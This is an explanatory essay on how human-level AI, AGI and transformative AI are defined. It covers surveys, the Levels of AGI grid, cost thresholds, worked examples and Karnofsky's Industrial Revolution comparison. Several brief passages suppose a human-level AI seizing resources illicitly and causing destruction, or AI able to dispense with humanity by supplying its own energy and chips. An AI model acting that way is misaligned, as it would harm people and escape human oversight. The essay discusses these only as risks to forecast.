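# Human-level AI and transformative AI: definitions, the Industrial Revolution comparison, and their use in arguments about risk

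## A threshold of ability and a threshold of impact

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches human performance across all, or nearly all, the tasks people do. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The agricultural revolution was the change from hunting and gathering to settled farming, and the industrial revolution was the change to mechanised manufacturing that began in eighteenth-century Britain. Researchers, companies and governments use both terms for the advanced systems they hope for or fear, and often treat them as interchangeable. However, human-level AI is defined by a threshold of ability, which a system crosses when it can perform certain tasks, whereas transformative AI is defined by a threshold of impact, which a society crosses when its way of life has changed enough.

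Different evidence bears on each. To judge ability, an examiner can set one system a range of tasks and compare its results with people's. To judge impact, economists need years of figures on output, wages and population, and they may still disagree about what caused the change. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, separate three moments: when a system with a given capability first exists, when people build it into widely used products, and when it begins to affect productivity, labour markets or security on a large scale. The gaps can be long. After American factories began to adopt electric power, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across manufacturing. Software can reach its users over the internet almost at once, so the delay for AI may well be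 shorter. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and researchers checked it, but the finding on electrification rests on earlier work in economic history.)

The ability threshold is much older than the impact threshold. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Typing hides looks and voice, so only intellectual abilities count. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questions. He also conceded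 that a machine might lose the game because it thought in a way quite unlike a person. Five years later McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, planned a summer's work on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point to Herbert Simon as a pioneer who did not take the human mind as his model. In 1965 he discussed, in purely economic terms, machines that could fill any human function in an organisation. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, proposed classifying AI by its impact instead. He was choosing causes for a grant-making body, the Open Philanthropy Project, and wanted to know how many people a development would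 affect and how deeply, so he began with the largest changes in history and considered whether AI could match them.

### How AGI and superintelligence fit in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are also defined by ability. AGI is AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks about as well as people, and many writers use it as a synonym for human-level AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the term for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *From AGI to ASI* sets a higher threshold, requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem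 with the technology of 2010.

How general a system is and how capable it is are separate matters. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Machine skills develop at different rates, so by the time a system acquires the last human skill, it will be far better than people at many others. AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* gives arithmetic as the obvious example. The phrase "human-level" is therefore odd, because a machine that met the standard on every task would seem more like a superhuman colleague than an equal.

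Transformative AI has no fixed place on this scale. Karnofsky expected that anything deserving one of the ability names would probably also be transformative, but he deliberately allowed for systems that transform society while lacking many human abilities. Others use the term differently. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, defines transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, which is a threshold of ability. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, would call AI transformative once it passes an "Economic Turing Test" for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve. Although the weighting is economic, a system could pass this test before the economy had changed at all.

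Public claims about AGI are even less precise. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "I do think we're there". According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Without these, we can't say what would show them to be wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told an interviewer in 2025 that AGI is "not a super useful term", according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*.

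### Some economic vocabulary

Judging an impact threshold requires a few measures from economics. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and GDP per capita is GDP divided by population. An island of 1,000 people with a yearly output of $20 million has a GDP per capita of $20,000. If its population and output both double, its GDP per capita stays the same, so historians prefer GDP per capita to total output as a rough gauge of living standards. It is rough because it doesn't measure how income is distributed among the islanders.

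If GDP per capita rises from $20,000 to $20,400 in a year, after adjusting for inflation, its growth rate is 2 per cent. Its doubling time, the number of years it takes to double at a steady rate, is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. Income per person therefore doubles in about 35 years at 2 per cent and in about 700 years at 0.1 per cent. This rule follows from compound growth. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year has doubled after T years when (1 + g)^T = 2, so T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Since ln 2 is about 0.69 and ln(1 + g) is close to g when g is small, T is about 0.69/g. The rule is less accurate at high rates. For growth of 30 per cent a year it gives 2.3 years, while the exact answer is 2.6. Modest differences in the growth rate compound into very large differences in size. Over 70 years, an economy that grows at 1 per cent a year doubles, while one that grows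 at 3 per cent becomes about eight times as large.

Output can grow because people use more labour and capital or because they use what they have better. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, measures the second kind of growth. For example, a bakery might have 20 workers and 10 ovens and sell 2,000 loaves a day. If the owner hires two more workers, buys one more oven and sells 2,200 loaves, total factor productivity has not changed, because inputs and output both rose by 10 per cent. If she rearranges the shifts and gets 2,200 loaves from the original workers and ovens, it has risen by 10 per cent. Economists often write this as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly output responds to capital, and A is total factor productivity. AI could in effect add to L by doing ordinary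 jobs, and could also raise A by making discoveries.

A general purpose technology has a wide range of uses and many spillovers into other activities. It typically starts out crude and has much room for improvement. Electricity is the usual example. It made the light bulb and the telephone possible and changed work in almost every industry. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, permanently changed warfare and diplomacy but left most of the economy unchanged. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that even electricity did not by itself change the nature of civilisation as the agricultural revolution did. AI could therefore become as important as electricity without being transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

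### Two cases in which the thresholds come apart

Suppose a company builds a machine that does every task as well as a person but costs a thousand times the human wage to run. Where an accountant charges $40 an hour, the machine costs $40,000. Hardly anyone would use it. Even a buyer for whom an hour of work was worth $1 million would hire a person, who could do the same work for a thousandth of the price. Wages, employment and GDP would therefore stay roughly as they were.

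AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, distinguishes "human-level at any cost" from "human-level at human cost" for this reason. The expensive machine meets only the first standard. It also would not count as high-level machine intelligence in the project's expert surveys, whose definition requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. Karnofsky's expectation that human-level systems would be transformative does not cover it either, because he based that expectation on machines that could do most jobs at costs in the same range as human employees.

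Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, such a thousandfold gap in cost would close in about five years, because 4^5 is 1,024. The prices that AI companies charge for reaching a given benchmark score have fallen faster since 2023, by a factor of 13 a year in one of the estimates they cite, which would close the gap in under three years. These figures cover only computing, not the robots a machine would need for many of the tasks people do. A trend measured on present models also may not hold for the price of a far more capable one. AI Impacts considered it hard to infer anything useful about the delay, even assuming that hardware keeps getting cheaper.

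Human-level AI might matter a good deal even while it remained expensive. AI Impacts considers the "at any cost" standard the relevant one for how people will react to human-level AI, and for whether such a system would seize resources illicitly and cause destruction. A single copy would be enough to raise those problems.

Suppose instead that a system can do scientific research but nothing else, so it cannot negotiate a lease or look after a child. No one would call it human-level. But with its help, scientists make in one year the progress that used to take ten. If new technology had been raising total factor productivity by 1 per cent a year, and the whole speed-up carried through to the economy, productivity would grow by 10 per cent a year and double in about seven years instead of 70. Karnofsky had this kind of case in mind when he wrote about AI that speeds up technological progress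 as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

AI could reach human-level ability without having a transformative impact, because that impact also depends on other work. Laboratories have to run experiments, patients have to take part in trials, and builders have to put up factories. Any of these can become a bottleneck task, one that machines cannot do and that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. For example, if AI found ten times as many promising drugs, the result might only be a longer queue for clinical trials.

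The system may also be less narrow than it sounds. Working scientists persuade funders, repair instruments, train students and judge which problems deserve a decade of effort. A machine that did all of this would already be near human level on most intellectual tasks, and the case would be much weaker. This objection applies less to Karnofsky's more modest variant, in which AI accelerates a few highly important areas of science but remains limited elsewhere. Something similar exists on a small scale. Genewein and colleagues class AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as superhuman in a single domain, though nobody claims it has caused a new industrial revolution.

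The expensive machine would have human-level ability without transformative impact only until its price fell. The research system could have transformative impact without human-level ability for much longer, if a limited set of skills is enough to do a large part of science. Neither case shows how likely AI is to reach one threshold without the other, and three questions remain open.

One question is whether the two thresholds are well defined. "Human-level" doesn't specify which tasks, which people or what price, and "comparable to the industrial revolution" doesn't specify how much change is enough. Genewein and colleagues suspect that a series of large changes is more likely than a single transformative step.

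Another question is whether human-level machines would bring about a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* assumes that they would replace human labour entirely if firms used them. But Genewein and colleagues leave open the possibility that AGI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. They take the term "normal technology" from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

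The last question is whether the concept of human-level AI or transformative AI helps people reason about risk. An expensive machine that seized resources could do great harm before the economy had changed. AI-driven surveillance, which Karnofsky also counted as a possible route to transformation, could do great harm without approaching the full range of human abilities.

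## Definitions of human-level AI

Researchers have defined human-level AI differently for different purposes. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" as an improvement on Turing's imitation game. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, compares it with other practical tests. Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a questionnaire, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts kept the name for its own surveys but raised the standard. OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because the company's mission refers to it. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wanted a scale for comparing models, which they set out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing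 Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024). The newest definition in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a panel whose members forecast when AGI would exist.

| Definition | Which tasks | Standard of performance | Limit on cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (2005) | The jobs people ordinarily do | Acceptable | None | Included |
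| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | At least as good as a typical human | None | Not excluded |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Included |
| Full automation of labour, AI Impacts surveys | Every occupation | Better than people | Cheaper than people | Included |
| AGI, OpenAI Charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | None | Unclear |
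| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Most of a wide range of cognitive tasks | At least the median skilled adult | None | Excluded |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | Five times the cost of human labour | Excluded |

Nilsson argued that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including their jobs. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he also suggested measuring progress by the share of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. His lecture slides from 2008 list some of the jobs, including financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so software without a robot body could not do them all.

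MIRI considered this more demanding than two other tests of the time. In the coffee test, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had predicted that no one would ever build a robot that could do this. In the robot college student test, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested in 2012, a robot has to enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn a degree.

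Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, asking about a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the phrase "human-level" because they found it elusive and likely to provoke resistance, and "artificial general intelligence" because it would associate the survey with one group of researchers. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have explained "most" too, since it could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do. For example, if ten of a country's 100 professions employ 60 per cent of its workers, a machine that mastered only the other 90 could do most professions but not the ones most people work in.

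AI Impacts used the abbreviation HLMI for a much higher threshold. Its 2016 and 2022 surveys defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom's definition used "most" instead of "every" and "at least as well" instead of "better", and it had no condition on cost, so dates for HLMI from their survey and the AI Impacts surveys are not comparable. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

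The AI Impacts surveys include a second milestone, full automation of labour, which is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, then HLMI and full automation arrive at the same time. They could arrive at different times only if an occupation involves something that a list of its tasks omits, such as deciding which task to do next.

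OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues liked the definition's focus on what a system can do and its use of economic value as a measure, but pointed out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They also worried that no one could measure the value of a system's work until it was in use, and that laws or ethical objections might keep a capable system out of the workplace for years.

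### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid. One dimension is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can do that well.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | General non-AI |
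| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | Emerging AGI |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | Exceptional AGI |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | Artificial superintelligence |

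A machine at the 90th percentile does better than 90 out of 100 people in the comparison group, so its percentile depends on who is in the group. From level 2 upwards, Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. Including everyone else would make the machine rank much higher. If one adult in five can write English, a machine that matches the median writer is at the 90th percentile of all adults, because it outdoes the 80 per cent who can't write English and half of the 20 per cent who can.

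A general system's level is the minimum it achieves on most tasks. A Competent AGI has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks but may be far better on some. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. Morris and colleagues did not say exactly what share of tasks a system must pass. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

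Two people could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because their definitions correspond to different levels of the grid. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI, because they could discuss many topics and do many kinds of task. This corresponds to Emerging AGI in the grid. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition three levels higher, at Exceptional AGI.

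### Further differences between the definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. Its definition specifies most of what the older ones left vague, including the year of the human performance. A machine has to beat professionals as they worked in 2025. Without a fixed year, the standard could keep rising as professionals used better AI tools, and a machine might never outperform a person who was using the same machine. The institute's report is not entirely consistent, though, because a footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile. The panel members forecast when more than half of them would agree that a system met the definition, rather than when a system would meet it.

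Other writers choose less exceptional people for the comparison. In the version that the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025) considered most defensible, the machine also has to do about 90 per cent of economically important tasks, excluding those that involve handling physical objects. But it only has to compete with an average professional on quality, speed and cost.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence began to leave out physical work fairly recently. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term at first covered any task a person could do, including fixing a car. When robotics fell behind computing, most of the field narrowed it to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. It is unclear whether OpenAI's definition covers physical work, since it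 refers to economically valuable work, which includes jobs like roofing. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

The definitions also differ in how much human help they allow a machine. AI Impacts requires unaided machines and OpenAI requires highly autonomous ones, while Togelius would allow a simple prompt or a single example. A programmer who checks and corrects a machine's code might get excellent results from a system that fails all three standards. The people a machine is compared with may have help too. For example, Morris and colleagues would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver it would replace.

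Finally, the definitions differ on whether a system must be available for use. AI Impacts and Morris and colleagues require only that a machine could do the work. The Forecasting Research Institute also requires it to be commercially available, so a model that a company kept for its own staff would not count. None of the definitions in the table explicitly requires employers to have replaced workers, although OpenAI's may do so indirectly if economic value can be judged only by observing it.

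### The cost of matching a person

AI Impacts distinguishes two standards, human-level at any cost and human-level at human cost. Predictions about jobs and economic growth depend on the second, since employers have to find the machine worth paying for. AI Impacts also considers the second standard the relevant one for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate, as long as the systems cover their own costs legitimately. This may be too strict, because a laboratory racing its competitors might pay several times a researcher's salary to get the same result sooner.

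Comparing the cost of a machine with that of a person requires knowing how fast each works as well as what each costs per hour. If a machine costs c per hour and takes t hours to do a task, while a person earns w per hour and takes h hours, the machine's relative cost is (c × t) / (w × h). A machine that costs 100 times the hourly wage and takes ten times as long is 1,000 times as expensive per task. One that costs ten times the hourly wage but works twenty times as fast costs half as much per task as a person. AI Impacts warned that an early human-level system might well be both slow and expensive.

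The Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the cost of human labour falls between the two standards. At that price most firms would keep their staff, but some would still buy the machine for work such as urgent jobs at night or tasks where a mistake is very costly. AI could therefore meet the institute's definition of AGI some time before machines replaced most office workers.

### A worked example

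A hypothetical economy has five occupations, each consisting of a single task. They employ equal numbers of people at equal pay, so any three make up most occupations, most workers and most of the value of the work. A company sells a machine that can attempt all five tasks without supervision. The percentiles below compare the machine with people who do each task for a living, and the costs are per finished piece of work.

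| Task | Machine's percentile | Machine's cost relative to the wage |
|---|---|---|
| Translating contracts | 99th | 0.01 |
| Writing software | 95th | 0.2 |
| Auditing accounts | 92nd | 3 |
| Tutoring pupils online | 60th | 0.5 |
| Repairing roofs | 20th | 8 |

The machine is HLMI as Müller and Bostrom defined it, because it is at least as good as the typical worker in four out of five occupations. It is not HLMI as AI Impacts defined it, because it repairs roofs badly and at eight times a human roofer's price, and although it audits accounts very well, a human auditor is cheaper. For the same reasons, it does not meet the definition of full automation of labour.

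The machine's score on the employment test depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If it has to match the median worker, it scores 80 per cent. But about a fifth of the people who repair roofs for a living are no better than the machine, and their employers presumably find most of them acceptable. If matching those acceptable workers is enough, the machine scores 100 per cent.

Whether the system is AGI under OpenAI's Charter depends on which humans it has to outperform. It outperforms the typical worker in four occupations, which make up most of the economically valuable work. If it has to reach the 99th percentile, as Morris and colleagues imply by where they place the Charter, it succeeds only at translation.

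Morris and colleagues would exclude the roofing task. The machine performs at or above the median on the other four tasks, so it is a Competent AGI, assuming that it can also learn new skills and that the four tasks represent a wide range. It reaches the 90th percentile on three of the four, but 75 per cent is probably too small a share for Expert AGI. Its tutoring also falls short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Its auditing costs three times the wage, which is within that definition's limit.

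If the company improved only the tutoring, to the 95th percentile, the machine would become an Expert AGI and meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but it would still be far from HLMI in AI Impacts' sense. If every cost instead rose a thousandfold, even translation would cost ten times the wage, and hardly anyone would use the machine. It would still be HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition and a Competent AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition.

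### Objections and replies

If a machine has to match people at every task, it becomes human-level only when its worst skill matches theirs, and by then it is far better than people at most other tasks. The machine in the example would have to improve its roofing from the 20th percentile to the 50th. Roofing would then be its only skill at the median, while its translation would be at the 99th percentile and its average across the five tasks would be at about the 79th. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) concludes that the first "human-level" system is likely to be superhuman in practice.

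AI Impacts considered calling a machine human-level if it was competitive with a person, even if it had some superhuman talents and lacked other skills. It rejected this definition because usefulness is a poor guide to the traits that matter. Companies already pay more for some microscopes than for a worker, but a microscope doesn't pursue goals or put large numbers of people out of work. AI Impacts kept the stricter standard and warned that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system meets it. A definition that covers "most" tasks reduces this problem, since a single weak skill no longer keeps a system from qualifying, but the system may then lack a skill that some prediction depends on. For instance, a machine could meet the definition without being able to repair roofs, so its arrival wouldn't justify a forecast of mass unemployment among roofers.

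Another objection is that no single person meets these definitions, since nobody can translate contracts, audit accounts and repair roofs as well as the people who do each for a living. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes the usual standard for AGI as the combined intelligence of a large collection of top experts. It reserves "human-competitive" and "expert-competitive" for systems that do a broad range of tasks at the level of a typical professional or an expert, respectively.

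The comparison with specialists makes sense if the question is whether machines could replace workers. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists for most jobs, so a machine would have to be as good as an accountant to replace one. If the question is whether a machine has a mind as flexible as one person's, the ability to learn may be a better standard. A translator who can't repair a roof today could probably learn to do it. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan defined AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human, a standard that an individual person can meet.

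"Human-level" also suggests a single scale on which machines can overtake people. Such a scale has some basis among people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the shared factor g, but *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reports the criticism that many different causes could produce the same pattern of scores. Machines' abilities are much more uneven. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, warns that a machine with a given test score won't necessarily be able to do what a person with a similar score could do. For example, a person who passes a law exam can usually also notice when a client is confused, although the exam doesn't test for this.

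Each definition in the table needs only a list of tasks and a way to compare performance on them, not a single scale of intelligence. It is hard to agree on which tasks to list and how much each should count. Morris and colleagues did not propose a set of tests for their grid, citing the complexity of the work and the need for a wide range of perspectives. They recommended a "living benchmark" to which testers could keep adding tasks.

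Any such list involves judgements about what is worth doing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is like health in this respect, because calling behaviour intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval. They object that OpenAI's definition treats work with less economic value as less important. Looking after an elderly parent, for example, counts as economically valuable work when a paid carer does it, but may not when a daughter does it for nothing, although the skill is the same.

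Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar criticism of Morris and colleagues, who set out to provide a common language but left out physical tasks. They find this mysterious, because physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones. Morris and colleagues' reason is that physical abilities in AI lag behind the others. This explains why machines may master office work before nursing, but it doesn't show that nursing is a less important human ability. The criticism seems right, though it isn't necessarily a reason to avoid definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that definitions involve such value judgements, but want people to state them openly so that others can disagree. An economist who studies office jobs, for example, can reasonably leave out nursing if she doesn't then claim that machines can do everything people do.

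### Whether vague edges matter

One can accept all of these objections and still think the term was useful for a long time. Bostrom told TRT World that differences between definitions of AGI mattered little while it was far away, but that the details become relevant as it gets closer. In 2013, a machine that could do most jobs and one that could do every job were both so remote that researchers could discuss either without specifying which they meant. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this with planning a trip to New York. The direction is obvious from far away, and the travellers have to decide between Brooklyn and Broadway only when they arrive.

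The post also takes the current disagreement as a sign that AGI is close. This is weak evidence, since disagreement could also grow because more people are using the term or because companies gain from claiming success. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that people who think AGI has arrived and people who think it is decades away often rely on overlapping evidence. Judging how close AI is to each threshold requires looking at what systems can do.

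Bostrom's reply is also weaker once systems meet some definitions and not others. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that this has already happened. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. AI might have met all the definitions at about the same time if it had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, but its abilities are so uneven that it could meet some definitions long before others. She concludes that the term now causes confusion, since one person may use it for a model already on sale while another means AI that could run a civilisation without people.

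The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the term can be useful even though it is vague. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he compares forecasters to hikers who see a mountain in the distance and talk about climbing into the clouds around it. Hours later, they notice a faint haze and can't tell whether they are in the cloud yet. But they were outside it at the foot of the mountain, and they could have planned sensibly for poor visibility without knowing exactly where it would begin.

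Ord's comparison works well for plans that depend on rough timing, such as how soon to start safety research, but less well for decisions that depend on a particular ability. For these, Toner recommends naming the ability and the change it is expected to cause. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion could ask when AI will fully automate AI research. Someone worried that AI could dispense with humanity could ask when it will be able to maintain its own supply of energy and chips. These milestones are not perfectly precise either, but they make it clearer what people disagree about.

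## Definitions of transformative AI

Most definitions of transformative AI start from Karnofsky's 2016 comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He offered the comparison as a rough sketch. Because it leaves so much to personal judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets any one of three conditions.

### Three ways to qualify

One condition is that AI can do, without human help, everything that human scientists would have to do to develop some other technology, and that people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a new transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The AI doesn't have to work alone in practice. Karnofsky thought that scientists and machines might make faster progress together, and he specified unaided ability only to distinguish such systems clearly from those of 2016. Suppose AI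 could have designed a cheap fusion reactor by itself, human engineers helped anyway, and cheap energy then transformed the world economy. The AI would qualify even if most histories of the period focused on fusion.

Another condition is that AI must be able to do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of the world's wages. Because the year is fixed, new jobs that people take up later don't change the threshold. Pay is so unequal that AI could meet one of these tests without meeting the other. In a world of 100 workers, 60 might work on farms for $2,000 a year and 40 in offices for $20,000. The office workers would earn 87 per cent of all wages, so software that could do all their work would qualify without being able to do most jobs.

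The remaining condition is that an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of a transition. For example, a government might make organised opposition permanently impossible by using software to read every message and recognise every face. Karnofsky thought the details would determine whether surveillance counted.

The condition on jobs depends only on ability, the one on surveillance and weapons only on impact, and the one on science on both. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither the detailed definition nor the rough one strictly implies the other, although he expected anything that met the detailed definition to meet the rough one too. If AI could do most office work but governments banned it from offices, it would meet the detailed definition but not the rough one. Conversely, AI that made human scientists ten times as productive but could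 never do without them might cause a new industrial revolution and still fail all three conditions. One of his own examples, a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, comes close to this because someone else might still have to carry out the experiments.

Karnofsky made the term less restrictive than "AGI", "HLMI" or "superintelligence" partly because a system that outperformed people in only a few fields might have different benefits and risks from a superintelligence and still deserve a grant-maker's attention. The wider term also affects forecasts, because there are more routes to AI that meets it. If three independent routes each had a 10 per cent chance of success in some period, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 per cent. Karnofsky's estimate of when transformative AI might arrive relied on there being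 many routes, some of which didn't involve copying most of what a human brain does.

Other writers soon adopted the term, though not always with the same meaning. According to the forum LessWrong, the Center for the Governance of AI reused Karnofsky's definition in 2018. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected several other definitions. The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote of AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but this leaves "radical" undefined. Another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, used the term for AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. This sets a low threshold of ability, which a chatbot that can write both a poem and a computer program already meets.

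### How large a change, and when it counts

In a clarification for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote that most people who came across Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it. He thought this was understandable and that part of the reason might be the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than those that accompanied the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions, usually associated with electricity and computers respectively. He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history.

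In a footnote, Muehlhauser clarified that he thought there was a decent chance that developments within a few decades would more or less lock in AI's eventual impact, making it extremely hard to change. He didn't necessarily expect the full impact to occur in that time. He compared this to 1810, when the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may already have been all but guaranteed, although most of it had yet to happen.

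If this is right, a company could build transformative AI in 2035 and the economic figures for 2045 could still look ordinary. This fits Karnofsky's wording, since precipitating a transition means starting it, not completing it. But it makes the threshold much harder to observe. Historians can suggest that the outcome was settled by 1810 because they know what came afterwards, and even with that knowledge Muehlhauser wrote only that it "may have been". Someone living in 1810 couldn't have known the outcome was settled, even by counting the steam engines.

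### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected that people used "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. Consulting firms wrote that AI was already transforming finance, and the White House that it was transforming American life, while Karnofsky meant a kind of change that had happened perhaps twice in history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels of transformation, based on three properties of the change.

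All three levels require practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available by the time it had happened. Electricity qualifies because removing it would disrupt hospitals and trade and very probably cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons qualify because they permanently changed what a great power risks by going to war. A change can be very hard to undo without being important in this way. Typewriter makers adopted the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s, and it remains standard although many people think other layouts would be better.

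The other two properties are breadth (how many aspects of life change) and extremity (how large the changes are by the standards of the time).

| Level | Change it could cause | Historical comparison | Possible route through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Widespread surveillance or swarms of armed drones |
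| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate by talking to them, or software that learns to make decisions from records of past ones |
| Radically transformative AI | Also extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks, or automate much of science |

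The middle level is called simply "transformative AI", but Karnofsky used that term for something closer to the top level. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive by 2040 could therefore be about something like electricity or something like the Industrial Revolution, depending on whose definition the forecaster uses. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's naming thus added to the ambiguity they wanted to reduce. They still had a good reason to separate the levels, since many people consider the top level centuries away or impossible and may be more willing to discuss a change on the scale of electricity.

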